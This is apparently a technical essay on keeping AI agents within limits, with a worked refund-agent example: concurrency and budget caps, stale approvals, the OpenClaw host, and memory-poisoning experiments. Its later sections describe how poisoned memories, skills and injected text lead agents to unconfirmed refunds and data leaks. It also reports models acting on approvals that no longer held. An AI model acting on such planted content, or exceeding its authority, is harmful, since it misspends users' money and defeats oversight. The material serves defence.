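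*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects. The most severe cost one user about $2,150. In a wider set of 110 reports, which also includes missing features, retry loops were the largest group with 27, and another 11 involved agents delegating work to other agents. Khan looked for projects with such failures, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are. Overspending can also happen without a fleet of agents. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) relays an anecdote about one student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget.

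### Caps, queues and deadlines

Admission control needs caps at several levels. A cap per agent stops a runaway refund agent from crowding out other software. A cap per customer stops one person from opening fifty conversations at once, and a cap for the whole account limits the total number of agents. The shop might allow five copies of the refund agent, one active session per customer and twenty agents altogether. A new session must fit within all three caps.

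*Runtime safety and admission control*, part of the documentation for an Erlang agent toolkit, gives a sample configuration that allows 256 pieces of work at once. Each agent can run 16 by default, but a batch agent is limited to 4 and one that talks to users can run 32. Each piece of work needs a permit. The controller monitors the process that holds the permit and takes it back if the process crashes, so crashes can't gradually use up the capacity.

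When no permit is free, the controller either refuses the request or queues it. The sample queue holds up to 1,024 requests, each for at most 30 seconds. The controller picks the oldest request whose agent still has room, so one agent's backlog does not delay the others.

A queue's maximum length should depend on how fast it moves. If five copies of the refund agent each take 33 seconds per session, they finish about nine sessions a minute. A customer willing to wait two minutes should have no more than about 18 people ahead. The shop should immediately refuse anyone beyond that and tell them a colleague will reply, because their request would time out.

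By default, Lambda keeps asynchronous events, whose senders don't wait for a result, in a queue for up to six hours, according to AWS's *PutFunctionEventInvokeConfig*. A customer who wrote at noon might have phoned and received a refund before Lambda processes the message, so the shop should shorten that period.

Work that has started needs a deadline too. Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives* describes software that coordinates coding agents and checks their deadlines on each pass of its main loop. If a task blocks the loop, its deadline is not checked until the block ends. The refund agent's maximum lifetime avoids this weakness because the platform enforces it from outside.

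Bernstein also lowers its cap on agents by one when more than 20% of recent tasks fail, and raises it again when the error rate stays below 5% for about two minutes. This can contain a fault that produces errors, but not fraud, because a refund paid to a fraudster counts as a successful task. Errors never lower the cap below one, so a single agent can keep failing.

### Limits on sub-agents and shared budgets

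An agent that delegates work should not decide how many helpers it gets. In the system described in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), a governing layer outside the agents issues an identifier for each new task, up to a concurrency cap and a total for the whole run. Helpers can't choose their own identifiers. With a total of ten identifiers, the doubling bug would have stopped at ten helpers. The limit works even if the delegating agent doesn't cooperate or know about it.

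Agents can also start each other indirectly. If the refund agent emails a customer who is on holiday, the automatic reply could start the agent again and lead to another email. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes how its agentic workflows avoid such loops. When a workflow posts a comment or opens an issue through the platform's bot account, this does not trigger other workflows. GitHub's *Concurrency Control* also describes a default limit of one agent job at a time for each AI engine. The shop can ignore automatic replies and limit how many sessions one email thread may start.

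Budgets need the same outside enforcement. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that deducts a helper agent's allowance from its parent's, so they can't both spend the same money. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with €100 could give a helper −€50 and end up with €150. The next version required every allowance to be zero or more.

Agents can exceed a budget even when they can see it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a shared limit of 20 commands. Without enforcement, the team exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the current count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. When the harness refused the twenty-first command, every run stopped at 20, and average progress on the task did not fall.

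Fixed shares worked as well. One agent received 14 commands and another 6, and none of the five runs exceeded 20. The samples are small, but the difference between seeing a limit and enforcing it is clear. In an earlier trial, Heng's guard had no effect because it didn't count the quantity that the limit applied to. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted the number of refunds when its limit is in euros.

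The cost of running the model needs its own budget. Bernstein warns the operator when a run reaches 80% of its budget, issues a stronger warning at 95% and stops the run at 100%. It can't recover the cost of calls already under way, so five agents in the middle of a call could still take the total over the limit. Spending is unlimited if nobody sets a budget.

Khan's software avoids this overshoot by reserving an estimated amount before each call. The estimate has to be cautious, and the default sets aside four to six times the actual cost. The estimate also can't reliably cover models that charge for hidden reasoning, because the usual limit on reply length doesn't apply to that reasoning. For those models, Khan recommends the provider's own limits as the main control.

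### Retry limits and circuit breakers

Retries multiply when several layers each make their own. By default, Lambda retries a failed asynchronous invocation twice, for three attempts in total. If the harness also makes three attempts at each payment, one message can produce nine payment requests. With a third such layer, it could produce 27. Idempotency keys can prevent duplicate refunds, but the extra requests still cost money and may overload a service that is already under strain. Only one layer should retry, with a fixed maximum and a growing delay between attempts.

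A circuit breaker stops further work when a warning sign crosses a threshold. In Microsoft's TokenOps, a cost-control system for agents, a breaker that trips during a run blocks every later call in that run until an operator resumes it. Microsoft treats this as a last resort and tries to steer the run first, because stopping a legitimate run causes an outage.

A circuit breaker that responds to losses can act too late. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate $250,000 of losses that it could not recover by cancelling orders. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, every order stayed within its limit, but the losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With a thousand agents and the same $250,000 tolerance, losses reached 48 times the tolerance.

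A circuit breaker with instant information ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When its information was delayed by the length of the burst of orders, it ended at 2.2 times the tolerance. A shared budget that reserved money before each purchase stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs, but it admitted only 14% of the orders in the burst. Once the budget ran out, it also refused ordinary purchases until the next period.

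The simulation assumes that agents tend to act together. Mohammadi tested this on recorded agent runs and found that a single injected instruction caused the same outside action in an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it. A message that fools one copy of the shop's agent will therefore probably fool most of them.

A breaker is still useful alongside the daily limit. The shop receives only 15 messages a day, so four refunds in ten minutes would be unusual. A breaker that tripped on the fourth refund could let €800 be paid out first, but it would alert someone and save the last €200.

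### When the counter itself is unreachable

If the admission counter does not respond, the runtime can't determine how many agents are running, so it should not start any more. The customer's message is already in the session log, so it can wait. Agents that are already running can finish their conversations, but the proxy must still block refunds if it can't reach the budget store.

A counter that restarts can fail open even though it still responds. If the limit is five and the counter restarts at zero while five agents are running, it will admit five more. It should rebuild its count from the platform's list of running environments before it admits any more agents. Fire warnings need separate capacity that does not depend on this counter.

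Fixed shares can keep part of the service running when a counter fails. Suppose the shop splits its €1,000 daily limit equally between two offices, each with its own counter. If one counter fails, the other office can still pay refunds, and the total can't exceed €1,000. But one office may have to refuse a refund while the other has money left.

If each machine keeps its own copy of the full budget and the machines compare copies only later, two of them can spend the same money. Mohammadi calls such budgets advisory: "A budget that can be double-spent provides telemetry rather than control." A hard limit requires either giving each machine a fixed share or having the machines agree before each payment that could exceed the limit.

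### Setting a function's concurrency to zero

Reserved concurrency also gives the shop an emergency stop. AWS states that if an operator sets it to zero, the function stops processing events until someone removes the limit.

The setting limits how many requests a function may handle at once, and AWS does not say that it ends requests already in progress. An operator should assume that those continue until they finish or time out, which can take 15 minutes for an ordinary function. At two refunds a minute, a compromised agent could attempt 30 in that time. The operator should therefore first use the proxy's stop switch, which blocks the next refund from every running copy, and then set concurrency to zero so that no new copies start.

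According to AWS, when new messages arrive as asynchronous events during the stop, Lambda does not retry them but sends them to a dead-letter queue (a store for events a function could not process) or to another destination the operator has chosen for failures. They do not return to the function automatically, so the shop has to set up one of these stores in advance and process its contents afterwards.

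It should release that backlog through the ordinary admission queue. Sending all the stored messages to the agent at once would create the surge that admission control is meant to prevent. Staff may have handled some of the complaints by hand, so the agent needs their entries in the session log before it answers.

### Two refunds and one remaining €100

A cap on the number of running agents does not prevent two of them from relying on the same permission. Suppose the team has spent €900 of its €1,000, and two copies of the agent, serving different customers, each request a €100 refund at the same moment. The proxy reads €900 for both requests before it pays either, so both refunds go through and the team has spent €1,100.

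Each check was correct when the proxy made it. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this failure stale authorization. As with cached permissions, the facts behind a permission change before the proxy acts on it. The failure is easy to overlook because the refunds involve different customers and orders. They conflict only through the team's total, so a system that looks for two agents changing the same order will miss the conflict.

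In one of Khan's tests, helpers that shared a spending counter exceeded the budget in all 30 runs without a lock on the counter and never exceeded it with one.

Security engineers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines it in language-model agents and suggests merging the tool that checks and the tool that acts, so that no model call can come between the check and the action. The shop does this by having the proxy check the limit as part of each refund request. Merging makes the gap much shorter, but two copies of the merged tool can still run at once, as they did in the example.

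### Approvals that go out of date

When a person has to approve an action, the gap can last for hours. Suppose an agent asks a colleague at 10 a.m. to approve a €180 refund, when the team has spent €800. By the time the colleague approves it at 3 p.m., the team has spent €950, and paying the refund would bring the total to €1,130.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) identifies 17 published security advisories, from three agent products, about approvals that did not justify what the product then did. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, one product ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered the action. A user might have approved the command shown on the screen while the product ran it with hidden arguments.

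Capable models often fail to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered one of those facts partway through. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of 36 tasks without valid authority when nothing alerted it, and none when it received a notice. When it had only a tool for checking the status, it completed 22 without valid authority, because it seldom used the tool after the facts changed. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool in 34 of 36 tasks and went wrong in only two. The shop can't count on every model to be this careful, so the proxy has to check.

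The proxy must also check that the facts it finds concern the same approval. Suppose a colleague approves a refund when the order lists one broken kettle. Someone then corrects the order, and a second colleague approves the refund for the corrected version but later withdraws that approval. A proxy that searches separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current order will find both, even though no live approval covers the current order. Santos-Grueiro's system avoids this by requiring one complete justification whose parts all refer to the same approval.

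### Four ways to keep a permission current

| Method | The two €100 refunds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Global lock | The proxy checks and pays one before it looks at the other, which it refuses | All other refunds have to wait |
| Database transaction | The database treats each check and update as one unit, so only one fits | The transaction can't include a payment made by an outside service |
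| Reservation | One refund sets aside the last €100, so the other finds nothing available | Unused reservations can block genuine refunds |
| Recheck at commit | Both may pass an early check, but only one passes the final check | Work that someone has approved can still fail at the end |

A lock is harmless if the proxy holds it for a few milliseconds, but an agent that holds one during model inference can block all the others for minutes. *Position* (2026) lists this among the difficulties of borrowing methods from databases, whose transactions finish in microseconds.

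*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination methods on ten tasks in which agents competed to change shared systems. With locks, agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, each waiting for a lock another held, and finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have one after another. When the system let them work freely, rechecked at the end and restarted any agent whose information had changed, they ran at 0.93 times the speed of sequential work and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

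CoAgent instead tells an agent about a conflicting change and lets the model repair the affected part of its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as sequential work, but it relies on the model's judgement and on being able to undo actions. In 5% of trials in one test, a model misjudged whether a notice mattered. That error rate may be acceptable for editing files, but the shop can't always take back a refund.

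A recheck works only if nothing else can change between it and the action. If the proxy rereads the total and then pays in a separate operation, the total can still change before the payment. The recheck also has to cover every fact behind the decision. Heng changed a figure after an agent had read it, and a conventional check of the current rules let the agent act on the old figure in all ten cases. The check passed because the action was still within the rules, even though the reason for it no longer held.

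For refunds, the best choice is a reservation made inside a short transaction:

```
in one transaction:
    lock today's totals
    if spent + reserved + amount > 1000:
        refuse
    reserved = reserved + amount
```

With €900 spent and nothing reserved, the first request reserves €100. The second would bring the sum to €1,100, so the proxy refuses it. The proxy then releases the lock and contacts the payment service. When the service confirms the refund, the proxy moves the €100 from "reserved" to "spent". If the service confirms that it has not paid and will not pay later, the proxy cancels the reservation. While the outcome is unknown, the money stays reserved.

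The same method works when a refund needs approval. If the proxy reserves €180 when the agent asks the colleague at ten o'clock, the money is still available when the colleague answers at three. The reservation needs a deadline, because otherwise an attacker could request approval for several large refunds and leave nothing for other customers. The proxy must still recheck facts that a reservation does not protect, such as whether the customer has already received a refund.

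When the service that records approvals is separate from the one that makes the change, Santos-Grueiro's approval service can issue a single-use permission for one exact action. The other service uses up this permission as it makes the change. If a colleague withdraws the approval before then, the permission still works until it expires, so it should last only a short time. The system refuses the action if any required evidence is missing. The checks added less than a millisecond on average.

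### Policy-state serializability

Peng gives a precise test, policy-state serializability, for whether a system has avoided stale authorization. The policy state is the information that the rules depend on, such as the team's total. A system that handles requests simultaneously passes if its results could have come from handling them one at a time in some order, with each decision based on the policy state just before that request took effect. If one request finished before another began, it must also come first in that order.

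Let Sᵢ be the policy state before request i, reqᵢ the request and Qᵢ the part of the state that its rules read. The policy Pᵢ then gives the decision dᵢ:

dᵢ = Pᵢ(reqᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ))

If the decision is to allow the request, its effect Eᵢ produces the next state. If the decision is to deny it, the state stays the same:

Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ) if dᵢ = allow

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ = deny

For the two refunds, S₁ is €900. The first request passes, so S₂ is €1,000. The second would bring the total to €1,100, so d₂ must be "deny". Swapping the customers gives the same result, so no order allows both refunds. A system that paid both therefore lacks policy-state serializability.

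The definition covers only final decisions. A refund waiting for approval has no place in the order yet, and the system may still deny it after a colleague approves it. Reservations serve the separate goal of keeping approvals usable.

### How MasuGate enforces it

MasuGate is Peng's prototype of a runtime with this property. Policy authors write rules in a small language that can read approved information but can't change it, run loops or call arbitrary code. These restrictions let MasuGate work out in advance what each rule depends on.

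The trusted code that maintains the policy state declares which parts each rule and action may use. Peng calls these parts scopes. A scope might be named "team-budget:refunds", for example. The declared scopes must include everything the policy reads and everything the action reads or changes:

policy reads ∪ action reads ∪ action changes ⊆ scopes

When a request arrives, MasuGate finds its scopes and locks them. It then evaluates the rules, updates the policy state if they allow the action, and records the result before releasing the locks. Two refunds from one team share a scope, so MasuGate processes them one at a time, while refunds from different teams can run concurrently. The agent never receives a permission that it could keep and use later.

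For actions that need a person's approval, MasuGate can recheck the rules after the decision, hold the whole scope until then, or reserve only the amount required. It rejects a rule that has no declaration, but it can't detect when a declaration omits a scope, and in that case the guarantee no longer holds.

### What the MasuGate experiments found

Peng first repeated the race between two payments when the budget had room for only one. An uncoordinated check allowed both, as did Cedar, a policy engine that received the current total from the calling program. A global lock, a hand-written transaction and MasuGate each allowed only one. In a larger test, 256 requests competed for a budget with room for 50. The uncoordinated check approved an average of 79.4 and Cedar 80.8, while the other methods approved exactly 50. Cedar's result is due to how Peng connected it, since no policy engine can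 protect a total that another program reads and updates separately.

When actions took almost no time, MasuGate handled 88.9 a second, about 87% of the rate with a global lock. When each action took ten milliseconds, the lock's rate fell to 52.7 a second, but MasuGate's fell only to 86.4 because actions in different scopes could overlap. A hand-written transaction was slightly faster still, but it puts the rules inside trusted code. Five typical rule changes altered 22 lines of that code, compared with 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines of policy in MasuGate.

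In another test, one payment waited for approval while 16 unrelated payments and one competing payment arrived. A global lock preserved the approval but stopped all 16 unrelated payments. Rechecking afterwards let the 16 through, but the competing payment used the budget first, so the approved payment failed. Holding only the affected scope or reserving the amount preserved the approval and let all 16 continue. But both methods slowed sharply under much heavier load. With 64 teams, only 12.4% of unrelated payments finished during the one-second approval period when using reservations, and 7.5% when using scoped holds.

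The last experiment simulated a purchasing process with limits on daily cost, team budgets and stock. It compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, another system for controlling agents. The figures are averages over five runs of 256 purchases.

| System | Purchases completed | Purchases still valid when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
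| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate with transactions | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Microsoft's toolkit kept to the daily cost limit in every run because its own cost counter checks and charges in one operation. Its invalid purchases exceeded the team budget or the stock, which it checked before a separate database made the changes. The comparison tests only one way of connecting these products, and a developer could avoid the problem by putting those checks and changes in one transaction.

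Scripts made all the purchases, without a language model. Peng chose how many would compete for the same teams and items and set a high rate of conflict, so the results do not show how often real agents would cause stale authorizations. The scripts also could not react to a refusal as an agent might, by retrying or trying another approach.

The guarantee holds only if every change to the policy state goes through MasuGate or uses the same locks. If a colleague paid a refund through the payment company's website, MasuGate's total would be wrong. The prototype also protects only changes in its own database, but a refund takes effect at an outside payment service. Peng suggests reserving the money, recording the intended payment, sending it with an idempotency key and then settling the reservation according to the result. These steps are close to the shop's procedure, but Peng leaves designing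 and testing them to future work.

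## Long-lived stateful hosts compared

The refund agent leaves nothing running between messages and keeps its records outside its environment. Many people instead run agents on a long-lived host, a machine or process that keeps an agent running and retains its files and memory across many tasks.

### OpenClaw, an agent that stays on

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers and message through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it came out in November 2025 and can act without being asked. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, call it the most widely deployed personal AI agent of early 2026 and cite a count of more than 220,000 installations.

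OpenClaw's documentation describes its gateway as a single always-on process that handles routing, control and chat connections. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when a message arrives, the gateway gathers the chat history, the permitted tools and the installed skills, and calls a model. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. The default agent can write code and run programs on the owner's computer.

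OpenClaw stores its memory in ordinary files, which Wang and colleagues sort into three groups. "Knowledge" covers learned facts and the owner's habits, "identity" covers the agent's character, its rules and the owner's profile, and "capability" covers the skills. OpenClaw loads these files at the start of every session, and the agent rewrites them as it learns.

The host also holds the owner's credentials. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in its state folder may contain secrets or private data. The folder can include WhatsApp login details, access and refresh tokens for outside services, and transcripts with pasted passwords and command output. Anyone who takes over the agent's account on the host can read all of it.

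OpenClaw's developers designed it for one trusted owner. Its *Security* guidance warns that it does not protect users of the same agent from one another if some are hostile, and recommends a separate gateway and separate credentials for each group of people who trust each other. The refund agent takes messages from strangers, so if the shop followed this advice, it could not serve all its customers from one gateway.

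### OpenClaw's security record

Several of OpenClaw's settings deny by default. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. A project folder can't change the gateway's settings through its own configuration file, because OpenClaw ignores every variable there whose name starts with "OPENCLAW_", including any that future versions may introduce. However, OpenClaw's *Security* overview notes that its container images accept outside connections by default, and TechSpot reports that version 2.0 still leaves sandboxing off.

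Skills have caused the most documented trouble. MITRE (2026) found that third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly to its memory without a sandbox. Wang and colleagues cite a security company's count of 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported more malicious OpenClaw skills, including two that steal data from Apple computers. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, warns that many skills on such marketplaces come from users and may not have been rigorously vetted.

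The security company Trail of Bits has since audited OpenClaw's code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own announcement, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. OpenClaw's developers have fixed all that needed action. In some of the vulnerabilities, a check covered one resource and the agent then used another. The auditors also concluded that withdrawing a permission must affect tasks already under way, which matters more for an agent that runs for weeks than for one that runs for a minute.

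OpenClaw's skills are a more lasting problem than the 24 flaws found in it, because they have access to the whole machine by design. The number of flaws doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than software nobody has audited.

### What a long-lived host does well

A host that stays on keeps its tools installed and its caches full, so it goes through only one slow start like the 17-second one that Sivaraman and colleagues measured. This saves a lot of time for an agent that keeps needing new packages, but it would save the refund agent only about 0.4 seconds per start.

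The host can also keep a browser logged in, which helps with websites that have no API or that ask for a code from the owner's phone at each login. Direct access to files and local programs is useful too. Anthropic found that some connectors for Claude Cowork had to run on the user's machine because they worked with local programs such as databases. Anthropic also says that the disposable containers behind its chat service have a minimal blast radius but limit what Claude can do, since they offer no lasting workspace or access to the user's files.

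Anthropic makes this argument as a seller of agents that work on people's computers, but outsiders make it too. A researcher told Fortune (2026), in an interview about OpenClaw, that wider access makes such agents both more interesting and more dangerous. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw's main remaining attraction is that users own the hardware, the model and the data. Most users, however, rely on an outside company's model, and IMDA points out that OpenClaw may automatically send that company their messages and files.

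Continuity is easier to measure. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) simulated a back-office assistant over 60 sessions. In the runs without an attacker, 105 requests depended on 35 earlier details, such as a supplier's bank account. Three of the six models completed every request without asking the user anything. An assistant with no memory would have had to ask for the detail or look it up all 105 times.

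But that benefit comes from the stored memory, so a disposable agent that loads the same memory gets it too. Only the warm caches, open logins and local files depend on keeping the machine. None of these figures comes from running the same agent on both kinds of host, so they do not show how much a real task gains from a long-lived one.

### What builds up on the host

An attacker's program stays on a long-lived host until someone finds it. Finding it took more than 34 days on average in the industry report that Nagarajan and Sood cited. During that time, the program can collect every new password and message that reaches the machine.

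Settings also drift. An owner opens a port to test something and forgets to close it, or a skill changes a file that another skill relies on. OpenClaw provides an audit command that checks for such changes, and SecurityWeek describes an outside tool that runs 55 checks. These catch only the problems their developers thought to list, whereas rebuilding a machine from a known image removes every change.

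Credentials accumulate because deleting an old one might break something. Four entries in OpenClaw's list of sensitive files mention leftovers from older versions, including old login records and archived conversations. If the owner turns on sandboxing, the sandbox folders can also collect copies of files the tools read or wrote.

All this makes the host hard to replace. After a suspected break-in, OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells the owner to stop the gateway, close outside access, restrict the chats and change the credentials. One forgotten token could let the attacker back in. Restoring a backup is also risky because it may contain the attacker's changes. The shop has much less to do after an attack on the refund agent, because the platform has already destroyed the environment and the agent never held the payment key.

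### Experiments on poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means planting a false fact or instruction in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. In a 2025 experiment called MINJA, attackers who could only send the agent ordinary queries got their records into its memory in over 95% of attempts, and the later attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that MINJA's tests largely used idealised conditions, but a shop's customers can also send messages to its agent, which is the only access the attackers had.

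Wang and colleagues tested a working copy of OpenClaw connected to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as sending out a passport scan or cancelling subscriptions, and tried to cause each one with four models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Without poisoning, the harmful request succeeded 24.6% of the time on average. The rate rose to 74.4% with poisoned knowledge files, 68.3% with poisoned skills and 64.3% with poisoned identity files.

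The agent normally asked for confirmation before refunding every recent charge. After the researchers planted a memory that such batches were routine, it issued all the refunds in response to a casual request. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, attacks in a skill's written instructions succeeded 3.3% of the time, but attacks in a skill's script succeeded 100% of the time because the script ran without the model reading it.

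The researchers sent the planted text through the same Telegram connection as the owner's requests, so their figures measure what happens once an attacker's text reaches the agent as a message. They don't measure how hard it is to deliver that text.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a wider test, found lower but still high rates. It ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, half of them using OpenClaw. On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. The largest drop came after the agent had recalled the content and had to decide whether to act on it.

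In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) let the attacker add only one piece of text to one tool result, then followed the agent through later tasks with five memory systems. Depending on the memory system, the attacker's goal was achieved in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs with simple text, and in 30% to 71% after a second model had tailored the text to each system. In longer runs that mixed several kinds of work and began with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory, the range was 0% to 45%.

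In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the deployed assistants ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved planted memories in 24 of 25 cases. In separate tests of the whole attack, a planted memory led to the attacker's intended action in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was closely related to it, and in at most 5% when it was not. This makes customer-service agents vulnerable, because nearly all their conversations concern the same few subjects.

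### Fresh environments with old memories

Suppose the shop lets the refund agent keep notes for later sessions. A customer writes that kettles from one batch qualify for a €200 goodwill payment, and the agent saves this as shop policy. The platform destroys the environment seconds later. The next morning, another customer mentions a kettle, a new microVM starts from an untampered image, and the harness loads the note. The note compromises the agent again, even though the old environment is gone.

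In Yang and colleagues' longest runs, the attacker succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, the memory system with the highest rate. Even at this low rate, the shop, with 15 conversations a day, would have five or six bad ones a week. The proxy would still stop the agent at €1,000 a day, but it would have to do so every day until someone found the note.

Deleting the note may not be enough either, because an agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did, creating a second entry with the same falsehood. With the memory system A-MEM and the tailored text, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the falsehood got it at least partly from such newer entries.

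Disposable environments do help with the other two groups of files that Wang and colleagues describe. If the shop builds the agent's programs and instructions into the image, a malicious script or a rewritten rule lasts only until the environment ends. A new skill then has to go through the same review as any other change to the shop's code. This is a considerable advantage because skills were the hardest to defend. Even with the best defence in those tests, a checklist the model had to follow before acting, 63.8% of attacks through skills succeeded.

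The shop can avoid the remaining problem by giving the refund agent no notes. The shop's policies belong in the agent's instructions, and facts about customers belong in the order database. Agents that need a memory also need some way to limit the actions it can lead to.

### Provenance, expiry, review and rollback

A provenance record shows where each memory came from. Motwani tested two ways of using such a record, with 150 planted items per model. In the first, the model could see a label marking each memory as trusted or untrusted. In the second, the runtime also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not lead to a payment or disclosure until the user confirmed it. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

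| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models, but an operator who changes models can't assume they will be enough for the next one. Enforcement works whichever model is in use. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better than the first two columns suggest.

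Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from confirmations that the simulated user wrongly approved. That user approved one bad request in ten, and when it approved one in two, Llama's figure rose to 15%. Real people may do worse, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let through 86% of dangerous commands.

Enforcement also interrupts users when nobody is attacking. The share of requests completed without involving the user fell to 86% for every model, because agents had to ask the user one question or get one confirmation before acting on each genuine fact from an outside document. The runtime then treated the fact as the user's own statement. With labels alone, careful models asked more often, because the memory system merged the user's answers with untrusted notes and marked the result as untrusted. More than half of Gemini's questions concerned something the user had already told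 it. The runtime should therefore never merge trusted and untrusted entries.

Expiry limits how long a planted memory can persist before it takes effect. Motwani set untrusted entries to expire after 20 sessions, which also removed some genuine facts. Three models that had previously always had the details they needed were then missing one in 1% to 4% of requests. Expiry can also stop accurate information from causing harm once it is out of date. Chen and colleagues describe a supplier's document with payment details valid only until 30 June. If the memory keeps the account number but drops the date, the agent pays an obsolete account in July. The runtime should store the date in a separate field, so that a model's summary can't drop it.

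Review means someone approves a memory before the agent saves it. Wang and colleagues told their agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing the knowledge and identity files. Malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%, but legitimate ones fell from 100% to about 6%. The models could not tell the two apart. These figures count only changes the agent made, so an owner who approved the waiting updates would presumably recover many of the legitimate ones, but would have to read each update.

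Software is a poor substitute for that reader. *memorywire* (2026), which presents a format for recording memory operations, tested ways of cleaning a store that contained 30 planted entries. On its scale, doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, because a plausible false policy reads like a real one. The format's own provenance records scored highest, but the same team designed the format and the test.

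Rollback restores an earlier version of the memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists saved versions and write logs among the features that make this possible. A full rollback is simple but loses everything added since the chosen date. If the shop discovered a false note after 34 days, it would need a saved version at least that old, and restoring it would erase what the agent had learned from 510 conversations.

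Removing only the bad entries is more attractive but harder. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run, 67% to 93% of the planted items that undefended agents had saved stayed in memory, because nothing linked them to their source. With provenance labels, none remained. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories were also removed. Chen and colleagues measured this loss after asking agents to clean up their own memories. The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but only 56.1% of cases combined successful removal with no loss of required memory. Results ranged from 21% to 93% across combinations, so an operator has to test the exact set-up in use.

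Enforced provenance should come first among the four remedies because it prevents most harmful actions before anyone notices the attack, and because selective repair depends on it.

### Evidence and visibility

Destroying an environment also destroys the running programs, open connections and temporary files that could show how an attacker got in. On a long-lived host, an investigator may still find the malicious script, the altered memory file and the transcripts of earlier sessions.

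An attacker who controls an agent with full access to the machine can edit or delete the transcripts. OpenClaw's guide begins by stopping the gateway, which is sensible but discards whatever was in that process's memory.

Isolation can hide an attack in progress. Anthropic reported that companies' security software registered Claude Cowork's virtual machine only as a single opaque process. A company that must monitor all its computers may therefore have to choose between stronger isolation and better visibility.

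External logs recover much of what disposal removes, and an attacker inside the sandbox can't alter them. But they don't show what a program did inside the sandbox between two calls, and even a complete log can be hard to interpret. Anthropic warns that after a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. The shop should keep tool results as well as calls so that an investigator can find the text that misled the agent.

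The platform could also save each environment's changed files before destroying it. If every conversation left 10 megabytes of changes (an invented figure), a month of the shop's conversations would take up 4.5 gigabytes. These files contain customers' data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

After an alert, the platform could suspend the environment instead of destroying it. Suspension is normally a risk because it preserves an attacker's program, but in this case the program is evidence. Before suspending the environment, the platform should revoke the agent's identity and cut its network access. Nobody should resume the environment outside a sealed test system.

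Saved evidence can be dangerous to other agents. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff discussed the prompt that had worked in the company's Slack, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. An investigator who asks an AI assistant to summarize a poisoned log runs the same risk.

### Three ways to run an agent

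The table assumes that the per-call function gets a new environment for every call, which AWS Lambda does not provide by default. The table also leaves out poisoned memory, which survives in any of the three designs if the agent reloads it.

| | Long-lived host | Per-session environment | Per-call function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | None while the host is running | Once per session, often under a second from a snapshot | At every call |
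| Continuity | Files, logins and programs all remain | Files and programs remain until the session ends | Only what outside storage supplies |
| Persistence of compromise | Until someone finds and removes it | Until the session ends, or longer if the platform saves its memory | Until the call ends |
| Recovery | Rebuild the machine and change every credential on it | End the session and start another | The next call starts clean |
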